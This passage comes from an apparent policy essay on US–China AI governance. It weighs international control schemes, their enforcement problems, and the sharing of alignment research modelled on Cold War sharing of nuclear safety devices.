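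More ambitious proposals would create an international agency for superintelligence, place the most advanced research in one joint project, or stop frontier development worldwide. Rendall and colleagues think these face many of the obstacles that defeated plans for international control of atomic energy. Agreements also need enforcement, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum found few concrete ideas for it beyond severe economic sanctions. Sanctions would hurt both countries, which gives each a reason to comply but also makes each reluctant to impose them.

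Cooperation on safety research requires less of the two governments. Neither gains if the other loses control of its AI, so each has a reason to share methods of preventing this. During the Cold War, the US told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing alignment methods in the same way and inviting Chinese experts to existing international forums on AI safety. The US could start sharing without waiting for a treaty, but it would have to choose carefully what to publish, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it a better product or weapon.
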